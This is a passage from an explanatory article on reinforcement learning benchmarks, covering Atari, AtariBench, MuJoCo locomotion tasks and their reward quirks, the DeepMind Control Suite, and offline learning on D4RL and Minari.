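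A high Atari score is good evidence that an algorithm can learn one fixed game from its screen, but poor evidence that the trained agent understands the game well enough to keep playing well if a color changes or an opponent stands still. Researchers have to change the game to find out whether it does.

### Models that have not practiced

Vision-language models, which take in images and text, start with broad knowledge but no training run on the game they are playing. *AtariBench* tests them on 20 games in 30-second episodes.

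The game pauses while the model generates its response, so slow models aren't penalized. At each turn, the model receives the rules, the current frame, clips of its last three turns and clips of up to three recent turns that earned or lost points. It also receives a short text notice when it scores or loses a life. It then writes a short explanation of its reasoning and selects one to ten actions. Each action lasts a tenth of a second of game time, so a 30-second episode contains 300 actions. Every model plays each game ten times.

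Agents trained for a single game were available for 16 of the 20 games, and they ranked first on 14. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were the strongest of the general models.

The general models had the most trouble seeing how things move. On multiple-choice questions about game frames, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered every question about what was on the screen, but only 60 to 69 percent of the questions about motion, depending on how long it reasoned. In one game of Breakout, it described a ball moving down and to the left as moving down and to the right, then moved the paddle right five times. Longer reasoning did not reliably help.

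The comparison is uneven because the specialists had trained on the games they played. It shows that practice on a particular game still beat general knowledge there, but not which kind of player would cope better with a change such as a red paddle, because AtariBench uses only the original games. The tested models are also no longer the newest. GPT-5.6-Sol, which classified the other models' mistakes for the study, answered 93 percent of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 86 percent for the best model that played the games.

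### Whether Atari is saturated

Castro reports a widespread feeling that Atari is saturated. Agents have passed the human tester on both budgets and further gains are hard to find, so researchers have an incentive to move to benchmarks where improvement is easier to show.

In some Atari games, algorithms already score so close to the maximum that the results can no longer separate a good method from an excellent one. In the original games that Blüml and colleagues used, four of six algorithms scored between 18 and 20 in Pong, where the maximum is 21. Five of the six scored between 92 and 99 in Boxing, where a knockout at 100 points ends the match.

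Other games still have plenty of room for improvement. In Seaquest, the same six algorithms scored between 951 and 123,623 points, and the tester scored 42,055. Whether Atari is saturated therefore depends on the game, and an average over all games hides the differences between them.

Castro replies that nobody needs better video-game players, but that Atari remains useful for studying why algorithms behave the way they do. The games are familiar, varied and were not designed by researchers. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) goes further and calls the benchmark "far from being solved", because agents with high scores still fail when a game changes.

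To speed up such tests, they rewrote more than 45 of the games to run on graphics processors. A PPO agent can train on these versions for 100 million steps in under an hour, and researchers can change a rule by editing the code instead of searching the console's memory. On 15 rewritten games, PPO agents trained on the normal versions again scored lower under most changes, including ones that simplified the game. The rewritten games imitate the originals closely but not exactly, so their scores are not interchangeable with ordinary Atari scores. But since the result was repeated, the earlier failures were probably not a side effect of altering the console's memory.

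Other researchers already use Atari in this way. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on 13 original games and then tests them on HackAtari versions. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tracks what agents attend to during training. For Breakout, it also tests how well ten agents per algorithm handle changes to the game after every million training steps, and compares the results with the agents' attention.

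## MuJoCo: controlling simulated bodies

An Atari agent picks one of at most 18 actions at each step. To make a robot walk, an agent has to set the force at every joint, and each force can take any value within a range. Researchers call this *continuous control*, and they often test algorithms for it on bodies simulated with MuJoCo.

### The engine and the tasks built on it

MuJoCo, short for Multi-Joint dynamics with Contact, is a physics engine that Emanuel Todorov, Tom Erez and Yuval Tassa described in 2012. Given a description of a body (its parts, masses, joints and motors) and the forces the motors apply, it computes where every part will be a few thousandths of a second later. At each step, it solves a small optimization problem to find the contact forces, such as those on a foot striking the ground. DeepMind bought the engine in 2021 and released its code in 2022.

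The MuJoCo engine has no goals or scores. Those come from task suites built on it, mainly the locomotion tasks that OpenAI included in Gym in 2016 and the DeepMind Control Suite of 2018. In papers, "MuJoCo scores" usually refers to scores on the Gym tasks.

### Five bodies and their rewards

In the best-known Gym tasks, a body has to move forward as fast as it can. The values below are for version 5 of each task and come from the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, *Hopper*, *Walker2D*, *Ant* and *Humanoid* pages. Heights are in meters.

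| Task | Body | Numbers observed | Joint forces set | Simulated time per step | Bonus per step | Episode ends early if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | Two-legged runner | 17 | 6 | 0.05 s | None | Never |
| Hopper | One leg | 11 | 3 | 0.008 s | 1 | Torso drops to 0.7 or tilts by 0.2 radians (11 degrees) |
| Walker2d | Two legs | 17 | 6 | 0.008 s | 1 | Torso leaves the range 0.8 to 2.0 or tilts more than 1 radian |
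| Ant | Four legs | 105 | 8 | 0.05 s | 1 | Torso leaves the range 0.2 to 1.0 |
| Humanoid | Legs, arms and torso | 348 | 17 | 0.015 s | 5 | Torso leaves the range 1.0 to 2.0 |

The first three bodies move in a vertical plane, so they cannot fall sideways. Their observations include the positions and velocities of the body's parts, but not the distance traveled so far. Ant and Humanoid also receive the contact forces on each part, which make up 78 of the 105 numbers in Ant's observations.

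For Hopper, the reward at each step is

reward = 1 + Δx / 0.008 − 0.001 × (a₁² + a₂² + a₃²)

The 1 is a bonus for staying upright. Δx is the distance in meters that the torso moved forward during the step, so Δx / 0.008 is its speed in meters per second. The last term is a penalty for using the motors, whose settings a₁, a₂ and a₃ lie between −1 and 1. If the torso moves 1.6 centimeters in a step with every motor at half strength, the reward is 1 + 2 − 0.00075, or just under 3.

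If Hopper stands still for the full 1,000 steps, it collects 1,000 points in bonuses and nothing for speed. The penalty can't exceed 0.003 per step even with every motor at full strength, so the return is between 997 and 1,000. That is more than a quarter of the 3,800 points that the Farama Foundation's page lists as the task's "reward threshold". Earning the other 2,800 points requires an average speed of 2.8 meters per second, or about 22 meters in an 8-second episode.

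HalfCheetah, by contrast, has no bonus, so a return of 1,000 requires the body to average at least 1 meter per second for 50 seconds. The motor penalty is also a hundred times heavier per unit. An agent that chose its forces uniformly at random would lose about 200 points per episode to this penalty, which would account for most of the −280 that a random policy scores.

The bonus matters most in Humanoid, where standing still for a whole episode earns almost 5,000 points. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) noted in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* that earlier papers had counted the task as learned at 2,500 or 5,280 points. They set their own threshold at 6,000, because a humanoid can reach 2,500 by standing still for half an episode, and 5,280 is only slightly more than it earns by standing still throughout.

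### How the end of an episode shapes the score

When the body falls, the episode ends and the agent loses all the bonuses it could still have collected. A Hopper that moves at 2 meters per second and falls after 200 steps earns about 600 points, compared with 1,000 for standing still. An agent that is just learning to hop will fall often, so it can score higher by standing still. Mania and colleagues' algorithm found policies that kept the bodies motionless for a thousand steps. They had to remove the bonus during training, and they restored it for the final evaluation.

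HalfCheetah never ends early. A cheetah lying on its back can keep earning points as long as it slides forward.

The time limit also affects returns, because they add up over steps. Version 1 of the Gym tasks raised the limit to 1,000 steps for the robot bodies, so its returns can't be compared with those from episodes with a shorter limit. The speed terms add up to the total distance covered divided by the time per step, so in Hopper each meter adds 125 points, no matter how or when the body covers it. The agent that Pardo and colleagues trained could therefore gain reward by throwing itself forward just before time ran out.

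### Version 2 is not version 5

The tasks have gone through six versions, numbered 0 to 5. Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* describes most of the changes as customization options, technical improvements and bug fixes, but several of them affect what the agent sees or how it scores:

- **Walker2d:** In versions 2 to 4, the left foot had a friction value of 1.9 and the right foot only 0.9. Version 5 gives both feet 1.9, so the right foot slides less.
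- **Ant:** Version 4 left out the contact forces by default, which reduced the observation to 27 numbers. Version 5 restored them and added a penalty for hard contacts. The penalty can cost at most 39 points per episode, but the agent now has almost four times as many numbers to process.
- **Humanoid:** In version 4, a bug set the contact penalty to zero. The observation has also shrunk, from the 376 numbers listed in an earlier edition of the Farama Foundation's *Humanoid* page to 348, because the developers removed entries that were always zero.
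- **Hopper, Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid:** Before version 5, the body received its bonus even on the step in which it fell. That is worth only 1 point per fall, or 5 for Humanoid, but the developers say that correcting it makes learning faster.

Tasks with the same version number can still differ. Users reported in the GitHub issue *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3* that the contact forces in Ant and Humanoid were all zero under MuJoCo 2.0, so the rewards depended on the installed release of MuJoCo. Release 0.21 of Gym slightly changed the humanoid's body without changing the task's version number, and the Farama Foundation warns against comparing results from before and after that release.

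Smaller differences remain between engine releases because computers round their results, and doing the same operations in a different order can change the rounding, as the Farama Foundation notes on its *MuJoCo* page. The same policy can therefore produce different movements under different releases, as Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues explain in *Minari* (2026). A comparison is safest when one team runs all the algorithms on the same installation.

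### Random search over a table of numbers

Algorithms such as SAC and PPO train neural networks with thousands of adjustable numbers. Mania and colleagues wanted to know how many the Gym tasks require. Their policy is a single matrix M, a table of adjustable numbers. They rescale each observed quantity to a similar range, then multiply M by the rescaled observation to get the forces. For Hopper, M has 3 × 11 = 33 entries.

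Their method, *augmented random search*, starts with every entry at zero and repeats four steps:

1. Draw N tables of random numbers, δ₁ to δ_N, each the same size as M.
2. For each δ, run one episode with the policy M + νδ and one with M − νδ, where ν is a small number. Record the two returns, r₊ and r₋.
3. Keep the b tables whose better return was highest.
4. Update M using

M ← M + (α / bσ) × Σ (r₊ − r₋) δ

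Here α sets the step size, the sum runs over the b tables kept, and σ is the standard deviation of their 2b returns. If adding δ gave a higher return than subtracting it, M moves toward δ, and otherwise it moves away. The method uses only the total reward for each episode and doesn't track which action earned which reward.

Mania and colleagues compared its best average returns with published results for SAC and DDPG, an older algorithm for continuous control:

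| Task | Training steps | Random search | SAC | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2 million | 3,306 | about 3,000 | about 1,100 |
| Walker2d | 5 million | 4,205 | about 3,500 | about 1,600 |
| Ant | 10 million | 2,072 | about 2,500 | about 200 |
| HalfCheetah | 10 million | 5,024 | about 11,500 | about 6,500 |

Random search outscored SAC on two tasks, nearly matched it on Ant and scored far lower on HalfCheetah. On Humanoid, which many researchers considered the hardest task, random search's best policy averaged 11,600 points, more than any result Mania and colleagues had found in the literature. Random search typically took 21 minutes to reach 6,000 points on Humanoid, using a machine with 48 processors.

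The comparison makes random search look somewhat better than it is. Mania and colleagues tuned its settings on the same three seeds they used for the table, and they read the other algorithms' scores off published graphs. With 100 new seeds, random search learned most of the tasks about 70 percent of the time, but Walker2d only 20 percent of the time. It also learned Walker2d slowly, scoring 894 points after a million steps, compared with about 3,500 for PPO.

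Even if the comparison was unfair, a table of numbers can make every one of the bodies run, so a high score doesn't require a neural network's extra flexibility. *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control* (Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues, 2017) had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier with a different training method. Its linear policy scored 6,440 on Humanoid, compared with 6,482 for a neural network. A slightly richer policy, which passes the observation through fixed random sine waves before the linear step, beat the published neural-network results on five of six tasks.

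### Walking without looking

Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed the observation from the policy as well. Each joint follows a wave that depends only on time:

desired angle of joint i = aᵢ × sin(θ(t) + φᵢ) + bᵢ

The amplitude aᵢ sets how far the joint swings, the offset bᵢ sets the middle of the swing, and the phase shift φᵢ sets its timing relative to the other joints. The phase θ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward quickly and push back slowly. A general-purpose search method picks the controller's dozen or so numbers by trying combinations. The controller is *open-loop* because its output doesn't depend on sensor readings.

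A standard motor controller helps by measuring each joint's actual angle and velocity and using them to turn the desired angle into a force. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, since real robots usually come with one. But nothing in the system reacts to the body's height, tilt or speed.

They gave every method a million steps and ten seeds, and also tried the oscillators with three million steps:

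| Task | SAC | PPO | DDPG | Random search | Oscillators | Oscillators, 3 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 796 | 265 | 1,241 | 1,235 | 2,130 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 1,770 | 11,267 | 2,195 | 2,400 | 4,003 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,817 | 1,240 | 2,538 | 1,241 | 2,056 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 334 | 25 | 267 | 356 | 357 |
| Walker2d | 3,192 | 1,817 | 563 | 444 | 1,508 | 2,500 |

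(The paper gives PPO exactly the same score and margin of error on Hopper and Walker2d, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake.)

The oscillators did best on Swimmer, a chain-like body that has two motors and moves by bending from side to side. The program for that task fits in 35 lines. SAC did far better than the oscillators on the other tasks.

An Ant that did nothing for 1,000 steps would score about 1,000, so PPO's 796 and DDPG's 265 are worse than doing nothing. The oscillators' 1,235 on Ant and 1,241 on Hopper are only a little above the score for standing still. If Hopper stayed up for the whole episode, the extra 241 points correspond to about 2 meters of progress in 8 seconds, while SAC's score corresponds to about 24 meters. Raffin and colleagues call the oscillators' overall performance "respectable", which is fair for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but generous for Hopper with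 one million steps.

They also simulated a failing sensor by adding noise to the first number in the observation, and SAC's performance fell quickly. When they trained SAC with that noise from the start, it learned to ignore the number and still did well. SAC trained without the noise had therefore come to depend on a sensor it didn't need, and its ordinary score didn't show this.

### What the locomotion tasks measure

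These results suggest that the Gym tasks mainly test how quickly an algorithm finds a fast, repetitive gait for one body on flat ground. They test balance and recovery much less, partly because of how episodes begin and end. Hopper always starts upright, with each position and velocity within 0.005 of its standard value, and the episode ends when it falls, so it never has to get up.

Rajeswaran and colleagues disturbed their trained simulated bodies to test what they had learned. The walker walked well from its usual start, but even small pushes could make it fall, and it couldn't get up again. The swimmer couldn't return to its original heading after they changed it. The reward doesn't require a body to recover from such disturbances or to move in a particular style. With some random seeds, Mania and colleagues got humanoids that hopped on one leg or walked backwards.

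The tasks' defenders accept much of this. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the tasks, says that the bodies date from around 2012 and are not realistic, and that SAC and a similar algorithm, TD3, can solve even the most complex of them. It still calls the tasks a "cornerstone" in the development of reinforcement learning methods. Raffin and colleagues argue more specifically that the tasks have served as a testing ground for algorithms that now run on robots. Roboticists use SAC and its descendants, which researchers developed largely on these bodies.

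The scores still separate algorithms. On HalfCheetah, SAC scores more than four times as high as the oscillators with the same amount of data. Mania and colleagues pointed out that nobody knows the highest possible score on most of the tasks. Calling a task "solved" can therefore only mean that the body runs well. Younis and colleagues recently trained experts that score 1.34 times as high as D4RL's experts on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times as high on Walker2d, although they used newer versions of the tasks.

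Another defense is that the bodies are fine and only the tasks are too easy. Rajeswaran and colleagues made harder tasks by sometimes starting the walker on the ground and no longer ending the episode when it fell. The linear policy learned to get up and move forward, but its gait was less efficient than the neural network's. So the harder task did reveal a difference between simple and flexible policies, but the policy with 500 random sine waves still outperformed the neural network.

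### The DeepMind Control Suite

*DeepMind Control Suite* (2018) introduced an alternative to Gym that includes all of Gym's bodies and many more. It differs from Gym mainly in its rewards. *dm_control* (2020), which describes the software, explains that every task but one gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. A helper function gives a reward of 1 while a quantity such as speed or height is within its target range, and less as the quantity moves away from that range. Episodes normally last 1,000 steps, so returns on these tasks lie between 0 and 1,000.

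A score of 900 therefore means that the body earned 90 percent of the possible reward, whatever the task. You can average scores over tasks without the normalization that Gym scores need, and you can see when a task has no room left for improvement. However, two policies get the same score once both stay within the target range, so a cheetah that runs at twice the target speed earns no more than one that runs at the target speed.

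The tasks also never end early. A walker that falls receives little reward until it gets up, so it benefits from learning to stand up again. At the time limit, the software reports a discount of 1, which means the learner should still count future reward. This avoids a problem in older versions of Gym, where running out of time could be mistaken for falling over.

Difficulty varies widely across the suite. In the simplest task, the agent observes three numbers and outputs one, while for the hardest body, a dog, it observes 223 and outputs 38. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) puts all the dog and humanoid tasks in a separate hard group, so that easy tasks don't hide differences on them. *V-Simba* (2026), which trains agents from camera images, leaves out the easy group because of its low difficulty. A recent average for "the Control Suite" can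 therefore cover different tasks from an older one. HumanoidBench offers still harder problems, in which a simulated humanoid with dexterous hands has to handle objects as well as walk.

### Thousands of bodies at once

The original MuJoCo runs on ordinary processors, which can simulate only a limited number of bodies at once. Newer engines run thousands of copies of a simulation in parallel on a graphics processor. Google's Brax was an early example, and MJX is a version of MuJoCo written for such hardware. Running in parallel is faster, but *Survey on Physics Engines, Simulation Frameworks, and Benchmarks for Robot Learning* rates MJX's physical accuracy as medium and the original engine's as high.

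Parallel simulation changes which algorithms look good. A limit of a million steps favors methods like SAC, which reuse each step many times. When steps take little time to simulate, an algorithm that needs far more of them can still finish first, so limiting computing time becomes more useful than limiting the number of steps.

DeepMind's MuJoCo Playground is a collection of tasks built on MJX. The *Changelog* of SLM Lab, an open-source reinforcement learning library, lists PPO benchmarks on 54 Playground environments, 25 of which come from the Control Suite. Other Playground environments model real robots, and the developers have run policies trained in Playground on physical machines. According to Brown and colleagues, the software can change any physical parameter during training, including the shape of the terrain. This helps with *domain randomization*, in which researchers vary friction,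 mass and other properties so that the policy doesn't depend on one exact simulation.

Raffin and colleagues trained SAC and the oscillators to move a simulated four-legged robot about the size of a cat, using a different physics engine, and then ran both policies on the real robot. Neither method used randomization or a reward designed to make the motion smooth.

| Method | Speed in simulation | Speed on the real robot |
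|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 m/s | 0.04 m/s |
| Oscillators | 0.55 m/s | 0.36 m/s |

SAC had learned to change its commands very rapidly, which worked in the simulator because it left out the dynamics of the motors. On the robot, those commands produced jerky movements that barely carried it forward and could damage the motors. The oscillators produced smooth waves by design, and their 0.36 meters per second was the fastest walk recorded on that robot. SAC therefore did better in simulation and worse in reality, although the comparison used one robot and a deliberately bare training setup. Roboticists training SAC for a real machine would normally add the randomization and smoothness terms that Raffin and colleagues left out.

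## D4RL: learning from recorded data

A hospital may have years of records of treatments and outcomes, but it can't test an untrained policy on its patients. Offline reinforcement learning avoids such experiments by training the policy on a fixed set of recorded data. D4RL is the most widely used benchmark for this kind of training. Each step in its datasets consists of an observation, an action, a reward and the next observation. The policy is run in the simulator only after training, to score it.

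Fu and colleagues used simulated tasks because real-world records don't show what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Statistical methods can estimate this, but not yet reliably. In a 2017 contest on placing advertisements, even with an enormous dataset, the estimates were too noisy to distinguish the top entries from the baseline.

### Why a fixed dataset is hard to learn from

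Suppose a state offers two actions and the recordings contain only the first, which is worth 10. The second is worth 5, but the network was not trained on it and estimates 15. A learner that bootstraps uses the higher of the two estimates to value the previous state. With a discount factor of 0.99, that state's value comes out almost 5 points too high, and the error spreads to earlier states in the same way.

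An agent that can practice would soon try the second action, get a poor result and lower its estimate, but an offline agent can't make this correction. Because it picks the action with the highest estimate, it tends to pick actions whose estimates are too high, so the errors don't cancel out.

Fu and colleagues' first tests included SAC, an algorithm designed for agents that learn by practicing. They trained it on a million recorded steps of HalfCheetah, and it scored −4.3, slightly worse than random actions. Behavior cloning, which copies the recorded actions and ignores the rewards, scored 36.1 on the same data. SAC's performance after practicing in the simulator defines the benchmark's score of 100.

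Most offline algorithms therefore stay close to the data in some way:

- Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the value estimates of actions that the data don't contain.
- Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns its values from recorded actions only.
- TD3+BC takes the TD3 algorithm and adds a penalty for departing from the recorded actions.

This caution can make an agent miss better actions, as *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates with a two-armed slot machine. The first arm pays out half the time, and the recordings contain no pulls of the second. A sufficiently cautious agent always pulls the first arm, even if the second pays out more often. Ni and colleagues' agent briefly tries the second arm during the test, then settles on the better one. It gains much more when the second arm is clearly better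 than the little it loses when that arm is worse.

### The tasks and their recordings

D4RL has seven families of tasks:

| Family | Task | Source of the recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Locomotion | Make Hopper, HalfCheetah or Walker2d run | SAC agents at different stages of training |
| Maze2D | Move a ball to a fixed goal in a maze | A hand-written controller heading for random goals |
| AntMaze | Walk the four-legged Ant to a goal in a maze | A trained Ant heading for various goals |
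| Adroit | Use a robotic hand to twirl a pen, hammer a nail, open a door or move a ball | People, and policies trained on their demonstrations |
| Kitchen | Use a robot arm to complete four household subtasks | People |
| Flow | Control cars to keep traffic moving | A model of human driving, or random driving |
| CARLA | Drive a car using camera images | Hand-written controllers |

The locomotion datasets vary in quality. For the "medium" data, Fu and colleagues stopped training a SAC agent partway and recorded a million of its steps. "Medium-replay" contains everything the agent experienced on the way to that level, and "medium-expert" mixes equal amounts of medium and expert data. These mixtures test whether an algorithm can pick out the good behavior. In 2020, the algorithms mostly failed this test, scoring about the same with medium-expert data as with medium data except on Hopper.

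AntMaze tests whether an algorithm can join parts of different recordings, which researchers call *stitching*. Suppose some recorded trips go from A to B and others from B to C, but none go from A to C. The only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal, C. If C is 100 steps from B, an algorithm that learns values with a discount factor of 0.99 can work out that B is worth about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.37, and that A, another 100 steps back, is worth about 0.13, although no recorded trip from A earned anything. Behavior cloning cannot make this connection. In the 2020 tests, behavior cloning reached the goal in about 60 percent of episodes in the smallest maze and never in the larger ones. CQL reached it in 54 to 61 percent of episodes in the medium maze and about 15 percent in the large one.

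Rewards are rare in AntMaze, and the difficulty is working out which earlier steps led to the goal. Tasks with rare rewards are usually hard because the agent has to find the rewards by luck, but AntMaze's data already cover the maze thoroughly.

The Adroit hand has 24 degrees of freedom, and each of its tasks comes with only 25 human demonstrations. A policy that drifts slightly from what the people did soon reaches situations the data don't cover. On the hammering task, no algorithm in the 2020 tests scored above 5 when trained on the human demonstrations, while behavior cloning scored 126 when trained on a million steps from an expert policy.

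In Kitchen, the arm has to open a microwave, move a kettle, switch on a light and slide open a cabinet. The "complete" recordings show all four in order. Some of the "partial" recordings solve the whole task, but none of the "mixed" ones do, so the algorithm has to assemble the solution from pieces. (Younis and colleagues describe "partial" and "mixed" the other way round.) A score of 50 means two of the four subtasks were completed. In 2020, CQL scored 44 on "complete", 50 on "partial" and 51 on "mixed", so it typically finished about half the task and did best on the data that was supposed to be hardest.

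Many researchers skip the harder families. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the methods it examined had been tested by their developers only on the locomotion and Adroit tasks. It recommends a varied set of nine datasets that includes mazes and the kitchen.

### From a Hopper return to a score

D4RL uses the usual normalization, multiplied by 100. For Hopper, *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* lists a random return of −20.27 and an expert return of 3,234.3. In the 2020 tests, an algorithm called BEAR averaged 1,674.5 after training on Hopper's medium data:

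100 × (1,674.5 + 20.27) / (3,234.3 + 20.27) = 52.1

BEAR therefore scored about halfway between random play and the expert. But a hopper that stands still for a whole episode earns about 1,000 points, which is a score of 31 and more than the 29.0 that behavior cloning scored in the same tests.

The 2020 Hopper scores shouldn't be compared with recent ones. According to D4RL's documentation, a later release of the locomotion datasets (v2) fixed a problem with Hopper's performance. This may partly explain why behavior cloning scored 29.0 on Hopper's medium data in 2020 but 59.9 in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026).

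### Minari's new recordings

D4RL's original datasets depend on versions of Gym and MuJoCo that nobody maintains anymore, and they don't include the settings that produced them. In November 2026, Younis and colleagues described a new edition that they had recorded on current software. The new edition is part of Minari, a library of 338 datasets that stores each dataset with its environment settings, seeds and software versions so that other researchers can rebuild it.

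They also trained six algorithms on the new recordings, using settings from an existing code library without retuning them. *Filtered cloning* copies only the 10 percent of episodes with the highest returns. AWAC also copies recorded actions, but gives more weight to those it estimates to be better. Each score below is an average over several datasets:

| Task | Cloning | Filtered cloning | TD3+BC | AWAC | CQL | IQL |
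|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | 47.0 | 44.0 | 55.5 | 72.8 | 31.9 | 48.6 |
| Adroit: pen | 78.4 | 40.6 | 50.6 | 91.3 | 22.8 | 86.9 |
| Adroit: hammer | 53.9 | 53.6 | 37.1 | 55.6 | 0.3 | 57.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 82.3 | 73.2 | 62.0 | 84.6 | 67.3 | 83.4 |
| Hopper | 95.4 | 95.8 | 95.4 | 96.1 | 94.5 | 94.8 |
| Walker2d | 85.0 | 85.3 | 85.6 | 60.9 | 84.7 | 86.1 |

Some of these results are close to published ones. IQL scored 87.7 in the smallest AntMaze, compared with 87.5 on the original data. Others are far off. Behavior cloning never reached the goal in the large mazes in 2020, but it succeeded in 16 to 20 percent of episodes with the new data. Younis and colleagues built AntMaze with different maze software and recorded new trips, so they didn't expect exact agreement. The ball maze now has different reference returns and varying goals, so its scores aren't comparable with the old ones.

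On the hammer task, CQL scored 87 with expert data in 2020 but only 0.3 with the new expert data. CQL was the only one of the six algorithms that trained without rescaling its observations, so the new data may not have caused the drop. Younis and colleagues call their scores "sanity checks" rather than a leaderboard, and the hammer result is a good reason to treat them that way.

The three locomotion rows come from a separate Minari collection, which isn't a remake of D4RL's data. Minari uses stronger experts to define a score of 100, so reaching it on HalfCheetah takes about 16,300 points, compared with 12,135 in D4RL. A HalfCheetah policy that scores 100 in D4RL would score about 75 on Minari's scale.

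The quality labels don't match either. The agent that produced Minari's "medium" data for HalfCheetah is nearly an expert. Behavior cloning scores 95.2 on that data and about 40 on D4RL's "medium" data, even though Minari's scale is stricter.

### How far copying gets

Behavior cloning is the natural baseline for offline learning. If an algorithm can't beat it, the rewards and value estimates have added nothing. In Minari's locomotion collection, cloning scores within 2.3 points of the best algorithm for every simulated body. This is unsurprising because each dataset comes from agents of one skill level, so it contains little bad behavior to avoid.

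Filtering the data by return doesn't help much in these tests, and it can hurt when there is little data. Keeping a tenth of the 25 human pen demonstrations leaves only two or three, and the score falls from 56.9 to 17.5. In AntMaze, more than 80 percent of the recorded trips succeed, so filtering probably removes few bad ones.

Cloning does worse than offline RL algorithms when the data mix good and bad behavior. Zhang and colleagues report that on Hopper's medium-replay data, which include the agent's early failures, cloning scored 48.0 and CQL 95.0. The gap was much smaller on HalfCheetah's medium data, where cloning scored 40.5 and CQL 49.2. Cloning also does worse when the agent has to combine pieces of different recorded trajectories to solve the task. On one of Minari's large AntMaze datasets, it reached the goal in 20 percent of episodes, compared with 87 percent for AWAC.

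On Adroit, cloning seems to beat CQL and IQL, but much of its lead over CQL could come from six years of better code and tuning. Zhang and colleagues list average scores over six datasets of 34.8 for cloning, 15.6 for CQL and 19.7 for IQL. The CQL scores appear to be the ones that Fu and colleagues published in 2020, while the cloning scores come from new runs. On the human pen demonstrations, cloning scored 34.4 in 2020 and 109.9 in the new runs. Jackson and colleagues criticize quoting baseline scores from earlier papers because it carries old problems into new comparisons.

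In their main experiment, Zhang and colleagues used a coding agent instead of reinforcement learning. They gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, the source code and recordings for each environment and asked it to write a program that controls the body. On Maze2D, the programs averaged 177, compared with 62 for the best learning algorithm. On two of the Kitchen datasets, they averaged 90, compared with 54 for the best learning algorithm. The programs scored lower than behavior cloning on locomotion and Adroit.

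Maze2D scores can go far above 100 because 100 is only the score of the hand-written controller that recorded the data. The ball earns reward while it stays near the goal, and the generated program for the large maze brakes when the ball starts to drift away.

The comparison is unequal because the coding agent could read the environment's rules, while the learning algorithms had to infer everything from data. Still, it suggests that the maze and kitchen tasks are hard mainly because the learner doesn't know the rules. The locomotion and Adroit tasks remain hard even when the program's author knows them.

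### Good scores from wrong rewards

An offline algorithm can beat behavior cloning without using the rewards. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in D4RL's locomotion datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the original rewards with their signs reversed, which should make the agent prefer to do badly. They trained five algorithms on the altered data and scored the policies with the true rewards. Including similar tests on Meta-World, they trained about 16,000 agents.

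On several Hopper datasets, policies trained with wrong rewards often beat both behavior cloning and the policy that collected the data, and sometimes beat policies trained with the true rewards. They also kept the hopper upright for longer, although none of the wrong rewards encouraged this.

Li and colleagues explain this with two facts:

1. A cautious algorithm treats leaving the data as a bad outcome, so it learns to stay in situations that the recordings cover, and to do so for as long as possible.
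2. A Hopper recording stops when the body falls. A policy that stays within the data for a long time is therefore one that doesn't fall, and a hopper that doesn't fall collects a high return.

In Hopper's medium data, a recording's score is almost proportional to its length. When every reward is set to zero, the algorithm optimizes only for staying within the data, which is most of the task in this dataset.

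The explanation also predicts where wrong rewards should fail, and the results mostly match. HalfCheetah's recordings all last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate quality. In most cases, algorithms trained on wrong rewards did no better there than behavior cloning. On the medium-replay data for Hopper and Walker2d, which contain many different ways of staying upright, algorithms generally needed the true rewards to do well. Expert data are an exception, because an algorithm can stay within them only by acting like the expert. All five algorithms reached expert level with wrong rewards on the expert data for HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

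The effect also depends on the algorithm. It was strongest for two algorithms whose caution is mathematically guaranteed, while CQL with wrong rewards failed almost completely on Walker2d. When Li and colleagues trained agents with wrong rewards on Hopper and Walker2d, they also removed the final steps of falls, so those agents had no examples of falls in their training data.

They propose training with wrong rewards as a routine control, and they turn the result into a measure of how much a dataset helps:

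bias = J\* / (J\* − J_worst)

J\* is an estimate of the best possible return, and J_worst is the lowest return among the policies trained with the three false rewards. If J\* is 100, the bias is 1 when the worst policy earns nothing and 5 when it earns 80, and it counts as infinite when that policy earns 100 or more. With the algorithm Li and colleagues used for this measurement, the expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d have infinite bias.

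A high score on Hopper's medium data is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm is good at maximizing reward. HalfCheetah and the medium-replay datasets are better tests of that. The bias is still useful to someone who just wants a policy that works, because a cautious algorithm can do well even with badly specified rewards if the recordings contain only sensible behavior.

### Hidden trials in the simulator

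Offline algorithms have hyperparameters, and the easiest way to choose them is to train many policies, run them in the simulator and report the best. A hospital or a car maker couldn't do this, because it wants to avoid running policies of unknown quality. Fu and colleagues anticipated the problem and divided the tasks into one group for tuning and another for testing. Researchers were supposed to tune on HalfCheetah, for example, and then test on Hopper with the same settings.

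Many researchers have tuned on the test tasks anyway, often without reporting how many policies they tried. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, calculated how much this matters. They took published results for Hopper on NeoRL, another offline benchmark, and asked what return a user could expect after testing a few randomly chosen policies and keeping the best:

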